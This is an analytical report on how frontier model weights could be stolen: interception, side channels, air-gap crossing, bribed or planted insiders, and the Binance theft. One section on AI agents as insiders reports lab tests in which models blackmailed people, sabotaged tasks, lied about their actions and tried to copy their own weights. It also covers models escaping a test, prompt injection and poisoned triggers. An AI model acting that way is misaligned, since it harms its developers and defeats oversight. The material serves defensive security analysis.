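States have long tapped cables. In the early 1970s, US Navy divers attached a recording device to a Soviet military cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and the tap kept working until a former NSA employee sold the secret to the Soviet Union. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had collected data from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. A developer that moves weights between sites uses the same kind of link.

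A government can often get this access without divers. Around the end of the 1990s, the FBI monitored internet traffic with a wiretap tool called Carnivore, with court permission. A syndicate can't get a court order, which helps explain why RAND gave syndicates a 2 and the strongest states a 5.

AI probably helps most after the interception. An agency that records thousands of hours of calls needs people to transcribe, translate and read them, and language models can now do much of that work. Intelligence agencies don't publish how much this helps them. It mainly helps organisations that already have the recordings, so states will benefit far more than amateurs.

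Sorting data also doesn't decrypt it. Google responded to the Snowden documents by encrypting the links between its data centres, and a thief who records encrypted weights still needs the key. Intercepted conversations are easier to use than encrypted weights. By 1947, the Soviet Union was using light beams to listen to rooms from up to 1,600 feet away, and RAND says the materials for a crude laser microphone now cost a few dollars.

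Eavesdropping is a bigger threat to a developer's ideas than to its weights. An engineer may mention a method for training models, but 2 terabytes of weights are too much to read aloud. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that research ideas can leak through conversations and visible screens. A thief may also overhear a password or a delivery date, which may help them steal the weights by another route.

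### Weights from power use and radio signals

A chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. An attacker who knows a model's inputs can make several guesses at a weight, predict how power use would vary between inputs under each guess, and compare the predictions with measurements. The guess that fits best is probably right. The measurement of one run is called a trace, and the attacker usually needs many traces.

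Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used this method on a small Nvidia computer made for robots and similar devices. They held a probe next to the chip and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They modelled the chip's parallel calculations more accurately than earlier work had, which reduced the number of traces needed from millions to between 100,000 and 300,000 on average.

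They also pointed an antenna at a gaming GPU running a language model with about 1 billion weights, and could pick up signals from the GPU from 100 centimetres away through a sheet of glass. In their far-field tests they found statistical signs that the signal depended on the weights, but they describe this part of the work as exploratory. Detecting that a signal depends on a weight is much easier than working out the weight's value.

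*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by three of the *Kraken* researchers, shows how far the method is from stealing a whole model. It simulates an attacker with noise-free measurements.

| Target | Layers | Traces needed with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard encryption method | One step of the cipher | Fewer than 10 |
| A small image model | 8 | 5,000 |
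| VGG-11, a larger image model | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, a deeper image model | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The attack on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. A neural network discards detail as data moves through its layers, so the attacker has less varied data to work with in the deeper layers. Rounding also makes some wrong guesses about a weight produce the same result as the right one. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles data so thoroughly that each wrong guess about the key is easy to distinguish from the right one.

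The number of traces grew exponentially with the number of layers, quadrupling from 8 layers to 11. If it kept quadrupling with every three further layers, a 96-layer model such as GPT-3, from 2020, would need about 2 × 10^21 traces. Collecting them at a million per second would take over 70 million years. This is a crude extrapolation from image models, but even if the estimate is a million times too high, the attack would take decades.

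The simulated attack was much less accurate with realistic noise. When the noise was set to match an earlier experiment on real hardware, the attacker got only 33.9 percent of the bits right in the first layer of a trained model and 1.7 percent in the second, even with more than 12 million traces. Qaiss and colleagues concluded that better measuring equipment probably won't be enough and that stealing the whole model needs new methods.

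AI could eventually find better side-channel attacks, since inventing new methods is intellectual work and AI has recently produced new results in cryptography. Qaiss and colleagues also left open whether models that use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers would be easier to copy. A thief who accepts a rough copy needs far fewer traces than one who wants the exact weights, and the trace counts for the image models in the table already allow for this. But any new method would still need a sensor close to the right chips, in a building where thousands of other chips also produce signals.

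Side channels work much better for stealing small secrets. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering users' prompts and a model's answers from the radio emissions of small devices. A key to the weights would be worth far more to a thief than a few hundred of the weights. RAND nonetheless gave side channels a score of 1 for every attacker up to a syndicate.

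### Crossing an air gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A developer can't put the servers that handle customer requests on one, but it could keep stored weights or an unreleased model there. An attacker would then have to get malicious software in and the weights out without a network connection.

Attackers usually reach air-gapped networks through USB devices. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malicious software systems that did so over 15 years. ESET suspected states in every case, and many of the systems ran for years before anyone noticed. Almost half started automatically through a software flaw when someone plugged in the device. Almost half let their operators send in new commands, while the rest only sent data out.

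AI could help with intrusions into isolated networks, because attackers usually can't guide these as they happen. Someone would still have to bring the software in, but an AI agent inside the network could then decide for itself what to do next, as models already do in AISI's simulations. The agent would need a lot of computing power. Most isolated networks don't have that much to spare, but an AI developer's might.

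Air gaps are also imperfect. One of RAND's experts said that unintended internet connections occurred about 300 times a year on secret US government networks that test for them. Malware already inside a network can wait for such a connection. An attacker might also disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will connect outside equipment to repair it.

Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers through their speakers and by making cables and memory chips act as radio transmitters. These channels are slow. At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, sending 2 terabytes would take about 500 years. They could carry a password or a key, but to steal the weights, a thief would need a faster connection or someone to carry out a drive.

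### Cheaper tools, smarter analysis and robots

Falling equipment prices are the best evidence that these routes are not closed to criminals. The price of the interposer fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000, which an amateur can afford. This matters most for people who already have access, such as technicians who service the servers. They used to need an expensive laboratory as well, and now need a soldering iron and some patience. Everyone else still has to get past physical security. As tools become cheaper, protection depends more on who is allowed near the machines.

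AI can also recover secrets from noisy signals, at least when the secrets are small. RAND cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, who trained a neural network to recognise keystrokes from sound recorded by a nearby phone. An attacker who hacks an employee's phone might be able to collect passwords this way without sending anyone to the office. No comparable result exists for the weights of a large model. Qaiss and colleagues' work suggests that better analysis alone would not be enough, because too little usable information reaches the sensor.

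There is little evidence on drones. In 2022 the security researcher Greg Linares described an attack on a US financial firm in which two drones landed on the roof carrying equipment for breaking into the firm's wireless network. A drone can therefore sometimes replace a person sitting outside with a laptop. It can't open a server rack, and it has little to attack at a data centre that keeps its important machines off wireless networks.

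Robots could eventually make physical theft easier. If data centre operators start using them to replace drives and cables, an attacker who hacked one could handle the hardware without entering the building. Hacking the robot would take skilled digital work of the kind AI makes easier, and physical security would then be no stronger than the security of the robot's software. Sending in a robot from outside would probably not help, because a guard would be at least as suspicious of it as of a human stranger.

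## Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

An employee with access to the weights can steal them without exploiting a software flaw, stealing a login or getting past guards. RAND left insiders out of the threats that security level 2 (SL2) is meant to stop, even though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Dean thought weak protection against insiders kept companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024.

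An outsider who wants an employee's help can offer money, make threats or get their own candidate hired. The table gives RAND's 2024 scores for these routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and other willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bribery and extortion are unlikely to work for a lone professional but likely to work for a criminal syndicate. The difference comes mainly from the syndicate's money and staff, since hacking skill helps little with bribery.

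### Bribes, threats, planted staff and pressure on the company

The bribery route includes people who help out of conviction, out of resentment or as a favour. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that recruiters often make up a story that fits what the person already believes. An employee who thinks AI should be free for everyone might hear from an organisation that claims to want the same thing. One who wants companies to be more open about their models might hear from someone posing as a journalist.

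Sometimes a recruiter doesn't need a story. Ana Montes had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and openly criticised US policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her. She agreed to help, and from 1985 to 2001 she gave Cuba US intelligence secrets, including the identities of undercover officers.

Some states extort people's cooperation by jailing or torturing their relatives. A recruiter without that power can create leverage gradually, by asking for a small favour that breaks a minor rule and then for a slightly bigger one. When the employee refuses, the recruiter threatens to report the earlier favours, and may reveal that they were for a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list seduction, and point out that research conferences and the small community of frontier AI researchers create opportunities for it.

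A planted candidate is loyal to the attacker from the first day. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge and directed him towards the most sensitive parts of the British government, and he became a senior officer in MI6. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that few organisations would go to this much trouble, and that nobody outside really knows how often it happens.

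An attacker can also pressure the company itself. An investment or grant may look innocent at first, but the funder can later use the company's dependence on the money to demand access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese company Huawei used legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets. AI could draft the contracts for such a scheme but could not provide the capital.

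### What a recruitment takes

Recruiting an existing employee usually has four steps. Each involves some work that AI can do and something else that it can't supply.

| Step | Work that AI can do | What else the recruiter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a person | Searching public posts and job histories for access, grievances and money troubles | An employee with both access and a motive |
| Building trust | Inventing an identity and keeping up a conversation | Time, and often meetings in person |
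| Offering or threatening | Choosing the approach and wording it | Money, or the power to carry out a threat |
| Handling the insider | Giving instructions and technical help | An insider who stays willing, and a way to avoid arrest |

A bribe may well be the recruiter's largest expense. Suppose a syndicate spends $100,000 finding and cultivating an employee, then pays a $500,000 bribe. If AI makes the finding and cultivating ten times cheaper, the total falls from $600,000 to $510,000, a saving of 15 percent. An employee who helps out of conviction may want no money, so AI could save a much larger share of the cost. AI could therefore help an attacker with little money find and win over someone like Montes, though building trust would still take time.

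Every approach also carries a risk that the employee will tell the security team. Suppose 1 percent of the employees a recruiter approaches would agree to help, 10 percent would report the approach, and the first report ends the operation. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports is at most 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, however many people the recruiter contacts. Lowering the cost of each conversation doesn't raise that limit, but choosing people better does. If 2 percent would agree and 5 percent would report, the limit rises to 29 percent.

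Both the recruiter and the employee risk arrest. A recruiter who works online from a safe country may avoid it, and AI makes it easier to do more of the recruitment that way. The employee usually lives where police in the developer's country can arrest them, and AI can do little to change that.

### How common insiders are

Nobody has a reliable count of recruited, coerced or planted insiders. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers know much less about human spying than about hacking, because the academic community studying it is weaker and less of it happens in the open.

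The most recent expert assessment is the RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026. It extends RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, and the researchers identified 44 routes by which insights could leak. The experts consistently treated human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious category, and they rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

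That seems to contradict the score of 1 that amateurs got for bribery in 2024, but that score was for stealing weights, while the workshop rated ways of stealing research ideas. Unlike weights, a research idea can slip out in conversation, and a former employee takes ideas to the next job. Dean made a similar distinction when he suggested that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights. The workshop ratings are also opinions about what would work, so they don't show how often anyone tries.

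There are few numbers on how common such insiders are, beyond an assumption in the AI 2027 scenario. Dean assumed that about 0.5 percent of the leading US company's privileged staff were actively leaking sensitive information to the other side, either as spies or under coercion, and that this share would peak at 1 percent in 2026. He chose the starting figure because it roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. By privileged staff he meant people with access to recent research secrets, who may not be the same people who can copy the weights.

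One wartime project is weak evidence for a forecast about technology companies, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. At any of these rates, the overall risk depends heavily on how many people have access. The table shows the chance that at least one person is compromised, assuming each person's risk is independent.

| People with access | 0.5% compromised | 1% compromised | 2% compromised |
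|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 98% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 64% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 33% |

In his conversation with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said he doubted that the head of any frontier company could name 50 employees who were each no more than 2 percent likely to steal the weights. Even if 50 employees each had a 2 percent chance of stealing them, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds.

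The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who knows that only 20 people have access can concentrate on those 20. Requiring two people to approve any copying helps more. With 20 people and a 1 percent rate, the chance that at least two are compromised is under 2 percent. With 1,000 people and a 0.5 percent rate, the chance is still 96 percent, so a two-person rule does little to protect a company that gives access to everyone.

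### A Google engineer and a bugged conference room

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages of confidential information about the systems it uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he joined Google in 2019 and began the thefts three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models (Business Today, 2026).

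In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice pointed to his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that he planned to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. In August the judge let the trade secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

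On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

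Ding took documents rather than weights, and the court case did not establish that a state had recruited him. A business opportunity seems to have been enough motive. His method was crude, yet he got thousands of pages out of Google, which suggests that access mattered far more than skill. A sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects to make millions. However, the law allowed up to ten years for each trade secret count, and a court might well punish the theft of a frontier model more severely.

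Another case began on 30 September 2026, when a recording device turned up in an executive conference room at OpenAI, plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors have not charged him with foreign espionage, and by mid-October the US government had not said whether he was acting alone, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

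OpenAI called the device sophisticated. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes it as a $14 development board, though it could still run sophisticated software. If the charge is true, the hard part was having a job that let him into the room. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace its origin, so AI can also help catch an insider.

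These cases don't show how common such insiders are, because prosecutions cover only people who were caught. AI companies clearly expect more cases. They have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

### Where AI does help a recruiter

AI makes it much cheaper to find people worth approaching. At the cost and speed of the AI in the German phishing experiment, an attacker could research 2,000 employees in about a day for $60. Someone who criticises their employer in public, as Montes did, would be easy to pick out. Debts and private grudges are harder to find unless the attacker has also stolen personal data.

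A model can also keep up hundreds of friendly conversations for months, in any language, and adapt its story to each person. How well this works for recruitment is unknown. Experiments on AI persuasion have measured whether people click a link or say they would comply with a scam call. Agreeing to commit a serious crime against an employer is a much bigger step, and many people would want to meet whoever was asking. A model is probably better at getting employees to talk about their work than at persuading them to steal weights.

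AI can help an extortionist search stolen messages for something embarrassing, but it can't arrest a target's relatives. A planted employee would be cheaper to train, because AI can help them prepare for interviews and do good work once hired. AI can also help fake remote applicants invent a work history and get through video interviews, though a developer can refuse to give remote staff access to the weights.

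AI probably makes the biggest difference after someone has agreed to help. An insider used to need technical skill as well as access, unless the outsiders could guide every step. Many employees can log in to the company's network but don't know how to get from there to the weights, and an AI model can work that out for them.

AISI's Zero Energy test resembles this situation fairly closely. The models started with administrative control of one network, such as a technician might have, and had to reach a goal elsewhere in the company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, although a real insider would also have to get past human security staff and the model's safeguards. An attacker may therefore no longer have to recruit one of the few people who can copy the weights directly. If 50 employees have that access and 1,000 others have a useful starting point on the network, AI may make the pool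 of potential recruits about 20 times as large.

AI probably has a small effect on whether a given employee will take a bribe or give in to a threat. It has a larger effect on which employees an attacker finds and how much damage each of them can do, so the claim that AI changes little here is only partly right. An employee who steals the files over the network is still limited by any cap on outgoing data.

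### AI agents with an employee's access

The division between skilled work and gating requirements depends on the insider being human. That assumption is becoming less safe as developers let AI agents write code, run experiments and manage servers. These agents may have the same permissions as an engineer.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat AI systems as potential insiders. Their June memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, concerns US government agencies and contractors rather than AI developers. It starts from the usual official definition of an insider as someone who uses authorised access, knowingly or not, in a way that harms national security. AI models now have such access because they run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform,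 has more than 1.3 million users.

Pistillo and colleagues rely on earlier laboratory tests for evidence of harm. In those tests, models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, secretly gained extra permissions, lied about what they had done and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. The researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They also note that a model could leak secrets by mistake, as a careless employee might.

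The memo contains no new experiment. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in ordinary use than in an artificial test. Their evidence supports the claim that models could act as insiders, but it gives no estimate of how often they would. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which goes too far. An AI agent and an employee with the same permissions could differ greatly in how likely they are to misuse them and in what would lead them to.

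Pistillo and colleagues make a stronger point about rules, which is that most insider programmes define an insider as a person. These programmes therefore check people's backgrounds and watch their accounts, but may not cover an AI agent with the same access. The researchers recommend testing models in realistic settings before deployment, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that prevent harm even if a bad action goes unnoticed.

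Outside the laboratory, the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion broke out of a test and attacked real systems. This shows that a model can escape its developer's containment, but not that it would steal weights for itself or for someone else.

An outsider might be able to exploit an AI agent that has no bad goals of its own. Agents read web pages, documents and code written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a critical flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that leaked private source code. They also warn that an attacker could poison a model's training data so that the model gathers or sends out secrets when it encounters a certain trigger, and that an internal assistant could show confidential work to employees who aren't cleared to see it. Security staff at frontier companies told them that these concerns were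 growing.

AI keeps getting better at the kind of digital work needed to manipulate an AI agent. If an agent can reach the weights, an attacker may be able to replace months of recruitment with a document written to manipulate that agent, and test it beforehand on a similar model. The attacker doesn't have to bribe or threaten the agent, and the risk of prison, which can deter a human insider, doesn't apply. Where developers give agents this much access, attackers may no longer need a willing insider.

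Agents are also easier to control than people in some ways. A developer can test a model against thousands of fake recruitment attempts, record everything it does and withdraw its access immediately, none of which is practical with an engineer. The tests provide weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. The developer can also bar all agents from reading the weight files, which makes them no more useful to a thief than employees without access.

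A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, whereas one engineer's willingness to take a bribe is little evidence that a colleague would take one too. Two-person approval therefore gives much less protection if one agent asks to copy the weights and another copy of the same model approves the request.

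## Operations that combine routes, and how defenders respond

Large thefts usually combine several routes. Stuxnet needed malicious software, front companies and a mechanic, and the people who got into Claude Mythos Preview used both a contractor's login and information from an earlier breach. One operation can include steps that AI makes much easier and steps that it hardly affects, so a ranking of single routes is not enough to judge a whole operation.

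The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a good test case because Binance published an account of each stage. The thieves had to get through engineers' computers, internal permissions and a guarded service, as someone stealing model weights would.

### The Binance theft, step by step

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, searched for an AI coding tool. The engineer then installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the case who said that an advertisement had placed the tampered version above the real one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned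 the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

In September they approached a different engineer through a real job-hunting site (Markovic, 2026, *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*). The engineer had two interviews, one with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. As a test, the interviewers asked the engineer to download some code, which went onto a Binance computer. The code contained hidden malware that Binance's security tools did not recognise.

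On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one they had tricked in June. That engineer's computer held a token that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used the token to run a program that reached the service for signing wallet transactions. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked, but the attackers didn't need the keys because they could get the service to sign transactions for them.

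| Step | Work that AI could make cheaper | What AI could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered installer | Altering the program, researching the team | An engineer who installed it |
| Sham job interviews | Inventing the company, writing messages and the coding test | An employee looking for a job, and people for the video calls unless the attackers faked them |
| Hidden malicious software | Nearly all of it | An employee who ran it on a work computer |
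| Taking over two more computers | Exploring the network, finding useful credentials | An internal AI tool that could help an intruder |
| Draining the wallets | Writing the script, working out how to misuse the signing service | A token with broad permissions |

Nothing in these accounts shows that the attackers used AI of their own. Ori Segal, whose company makes software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, said that "none of it required a model", and argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. Hackers have used the other methods for years, but AI could still have made part of every step easier.

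*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the Binance theft, an accusation North Korea denies. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that crypto companies suffer three or four hacks a day as AI aids attackers. Both statements about AI concern hackers in general, so the case provides no estimate of how much AI saved the attackers. Zhao also has an interest in presenting the theft as part of an industry-wide problem.

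If AI helped, it may have helped most by allowing more attempts. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt and the October theft was the only success, fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeeded. A group that could run twice as many sham recruitments for the same money could expect about twice as many successes, at least until companies noticed.

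Binance controlled most of the things listed in the table's last column. It could have given the token fewer permissions and the AI tool less access. Segal recommends running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Segal says this "removes the entire attack", which is true of the September step but not of the June one, in which the engineer thought the software was genuine. Segal also suggests promising not to punish job hunters who report a mistake. This costs nothing and could save weeks, because employees might otherwise stay quiet to avoid admitting that they were interviewing elsewhere.

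The theft also exposes a weakness in two-person approval. By 20 October the attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers. If Binance had required two engineers to approve each program by clicking on their laptops, the attackers might have supplied both clicks. The rule works better when each person approves on a separate device that displays the exact request.

A thief with the same access would have had a harder time getting model weights out. Short messages were enough to move the cryptocurrency, including 233 million units of XRP in four minutes, and unauthorised transfers went on for nearly four hours. In four hours, a connection of 1 gigabit per second could carry 1.8 terabytes, most of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples, but under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day the thief would get less than 2 gigabytes. However, nobody can freeze a stolen copy of a model, whereas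 Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

### What an insider is worth to a thief

When AI makes the digital part of a theft easier, an insider can become more valuable. Suppose a gang would gain $10 million from a set of weights and must complete two digital steps. In the earlier chain calculation, AI raised the chance of completing both from 15 to 63 percent. Suppose also that without an insider, the gang must get past a physical barrier that stops nine attempts in ten. An insider is then worth at most $10 million times the amount by which they raise the gang's chance of success.

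| Situation | Chance without an insider | Chance with an insider | Most the insider is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5% | 15% | $1.35 million |
| AI helps with the digital steps | 6.3% | 63% | $5.67 million |
| AI also finds a way past the barrier that works nine times in ten | 56.7% | 63% | $0.63 million |

AI can make a much larger bribe worth paying, even if it may do little to make an employee more willing to accept a given amount. Someone who would refuse $1 million might accept $5 million. A syndicate with a budget of $1 million couldn't pay $5 million in advance, but it could promise a share of the proceeds. The same applies to bribing a technician who can plant a device or a cleaner who can reach the right room.

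An insider's value falls again if AI can get past the barrier too, which could happen if the barrier is an electronic lock or a chip with flawed firmware rather than a guard. AI therefore makes insiders more valuable mainly at companies whose other defences are good. At a poorly defended company, the thief can break in over the network and has less reason to pay an insider.

The Binance attackers got much of the benefit of an insider without having to corrupt an employee. They tricked an engineer into running their code as part of a supposed job application.

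### Where attackers go when software gets harder

A thief who can choose between routes tends to choose the cheapest one that is likely to work. Suppose a theft through software costs $200,000 and a theft through a bribed employee costs $510,000. If the developer's defences double the cost of the software attack, the thief has to spend $200,000 more. If they raise it to $1 million, the thief switches to bribery and spends only $310,000 more than the original $200,000. Any money the developer spent raising the software cost above $510,000 did nothing to stop this thief.

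This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has measured how often weight thieves would switch routes. Some could not switch easily. A gang that works remotely from a safe country might look for a weaker victim before it tried burglary. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the freedom to choose a victim as one of nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage. But that freedom doesn't help a thief who wants a particular company's best model.

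States have the staff for every route, so they can switch most easily. Better software security would probably lead syndicates to target employees or other victims, and states to target employees and hardware. But AI is making software attacks easier, which draws attackers back to software. If a developer improves its software security as fast as the attackers' AI improves, attackers may not change routes at all.

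A developer still benefits from pushing thieves towards people and hardware, as long as it has staff watching for bribery and tampering when the thieves arrive. A thief can look for software flaws in private, but every approach to an employee or visit to a building risks a report or an arrest.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders used AI long before language models could hack. In *Tipping the Scales*, a study for CNAS, Withers (2025) noted that by 2018 up to 94 percent of malicious programs could change their own code, which defeats software that only looks for known threats. Machine learning helped defenders recognise such programs by other signs. Withers judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but gave three reasons why that could change.

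One disadvantage for defenders is the cost of running AI over a whole system, because they have to protect everything while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough AI search of one program costs $10,000, a company that uses 2,000 programs would spend $20 million to search them all, and it would have to repeat the search as its software changes and better models appear. An attacker who picks five programs would spend $50,000. A frontier developer's actual costs could be higher, since Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code.

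But the comparison depends on how much code can reach the weights. If the developer keeps the weights on isolated machines that run only 20 programs, it can search all of them for vulnerabilities at a cost of $200,000. It can also share the cost of searching common software with other users, because a fix to an open-source program protects everyone who installs it. The cost argument is therefore strongest for an ordinary company with a sprawling network, and much weaker for a small, isolated store of weights.

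Withers also expected AI to automate entire attacks. Complex operations used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and in September 2025 AI could do only the early parts alone. The argument has become stronger since, because the newest models can get through AISI's hardened test network by themselves in less than a day, so defenders who must hold a committee meeting before disconnecting a server will be too slow to stop them.

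The third reason is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose AI crashes a machine can often try another machine, while a company whose AI wrongly shuts down a service loses customers. Companies therefore test defensive tools carefully before letting them act. Nevo argues that these evaluations and approvals, which attackers skip, slow defenders down. In the policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino also expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments keep supporting them. They propose that US agencies use AI to run many more practice attacks on federal networks.

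Defenders have advantages too, and Lohn lists nine of them. They design their own network and can observe what happens on it. Attacks take time, and an attacker may have to get through every layer of defence. Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many parts for a single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. He calls the individual assessments preliminary.

A frontier developer is in a better position than most of the organisations in these debates. It has a great deal of computing power, and it can search for flaws with its strongest models before anyone outside has access to those models. If attackers get comparable models several months later, the developer keeps this advantage only if it repairs the flaws it finds within those months.

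### The repair backlog

AI may find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic said in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and the software's maintainers have to deal with each one. Better search alone therefore can't make software safe. If AI finds a hundred flaws in a project whose volunteers can fix ten a week, it helps them fix the worst ten first, but the other 90 have to wait.

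AI can write many of the repairs as well. Someone still has to check that a repair works and breaks nothing else, release it, and get users to install it. For open-source software, this work may fall on a few unpaid people. Once the repair is public, users need to install it quickly, because a model can study it and build a working exploit within hours.

A reported flaw that hasn't been fixed is harmless as long as no attacker knows about it. Attackers become more likely to know about it as more people search the same code with similar models. If the backlog of unfixed flaws grows, RAND's 2024 scores for flaws without a full fix may turn out too low.

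Without waiting for the maintainers, a developer can remove a program it doesn't need, write its own fix or move the program away from the weights. Nevo also wants the US defence research agency DARPA to fund tools that rewrite insecure software automatically, and to expand its work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, so developers don't have to find and fix them one by one. But it covers only the specified properties, so it would not have stopped an engineer from running a stranger's code.

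### What to protect first

A developer can't put every defence in place at once. The case for starting with software, logins and data caps is that AI is making digital attacks easier more quickly than any other kind, and many of the defences are quick to install. A developer can hand out security keys, remove unneeded programs and reduce permissions within months. A shielded building can take years to complete, and it does nothing about logins stolen in the meantime.

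*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with buildings and hardware because developers cannot add them quickly. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

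Thiergart and colleagues would put the most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights would sit in enclaves, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single site. Their main requirements include:

- Rooms without windows, if safety codes allow it, with interlocking double doors and shielding against radio leaks. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.
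- Shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power.
- AI chips that keep the weights encrypted except during calculation, block access by the host computer and resist tampering.
- A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

The chip protections are the clearest example of a measure that can't wait. A manufacturer has to include them before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Timing also matters for shielding, though less, because it is cheaper to build into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines.

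Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks and gaps in the plan. The limit on outgoing data could prevent training one model across several sites. Private companies may need government help to check their staff well enough. The isolated network still has to take in outside data, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect hostile instructions hidden in that data.

The isolated network also can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research on its own, and whose best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. A developer that sells access to its best model has to keep the weights, at least in some form, on servers that answer customers. For those servers, software security and data caps matter more than an isolated building, because attackers can reach them over the internet.

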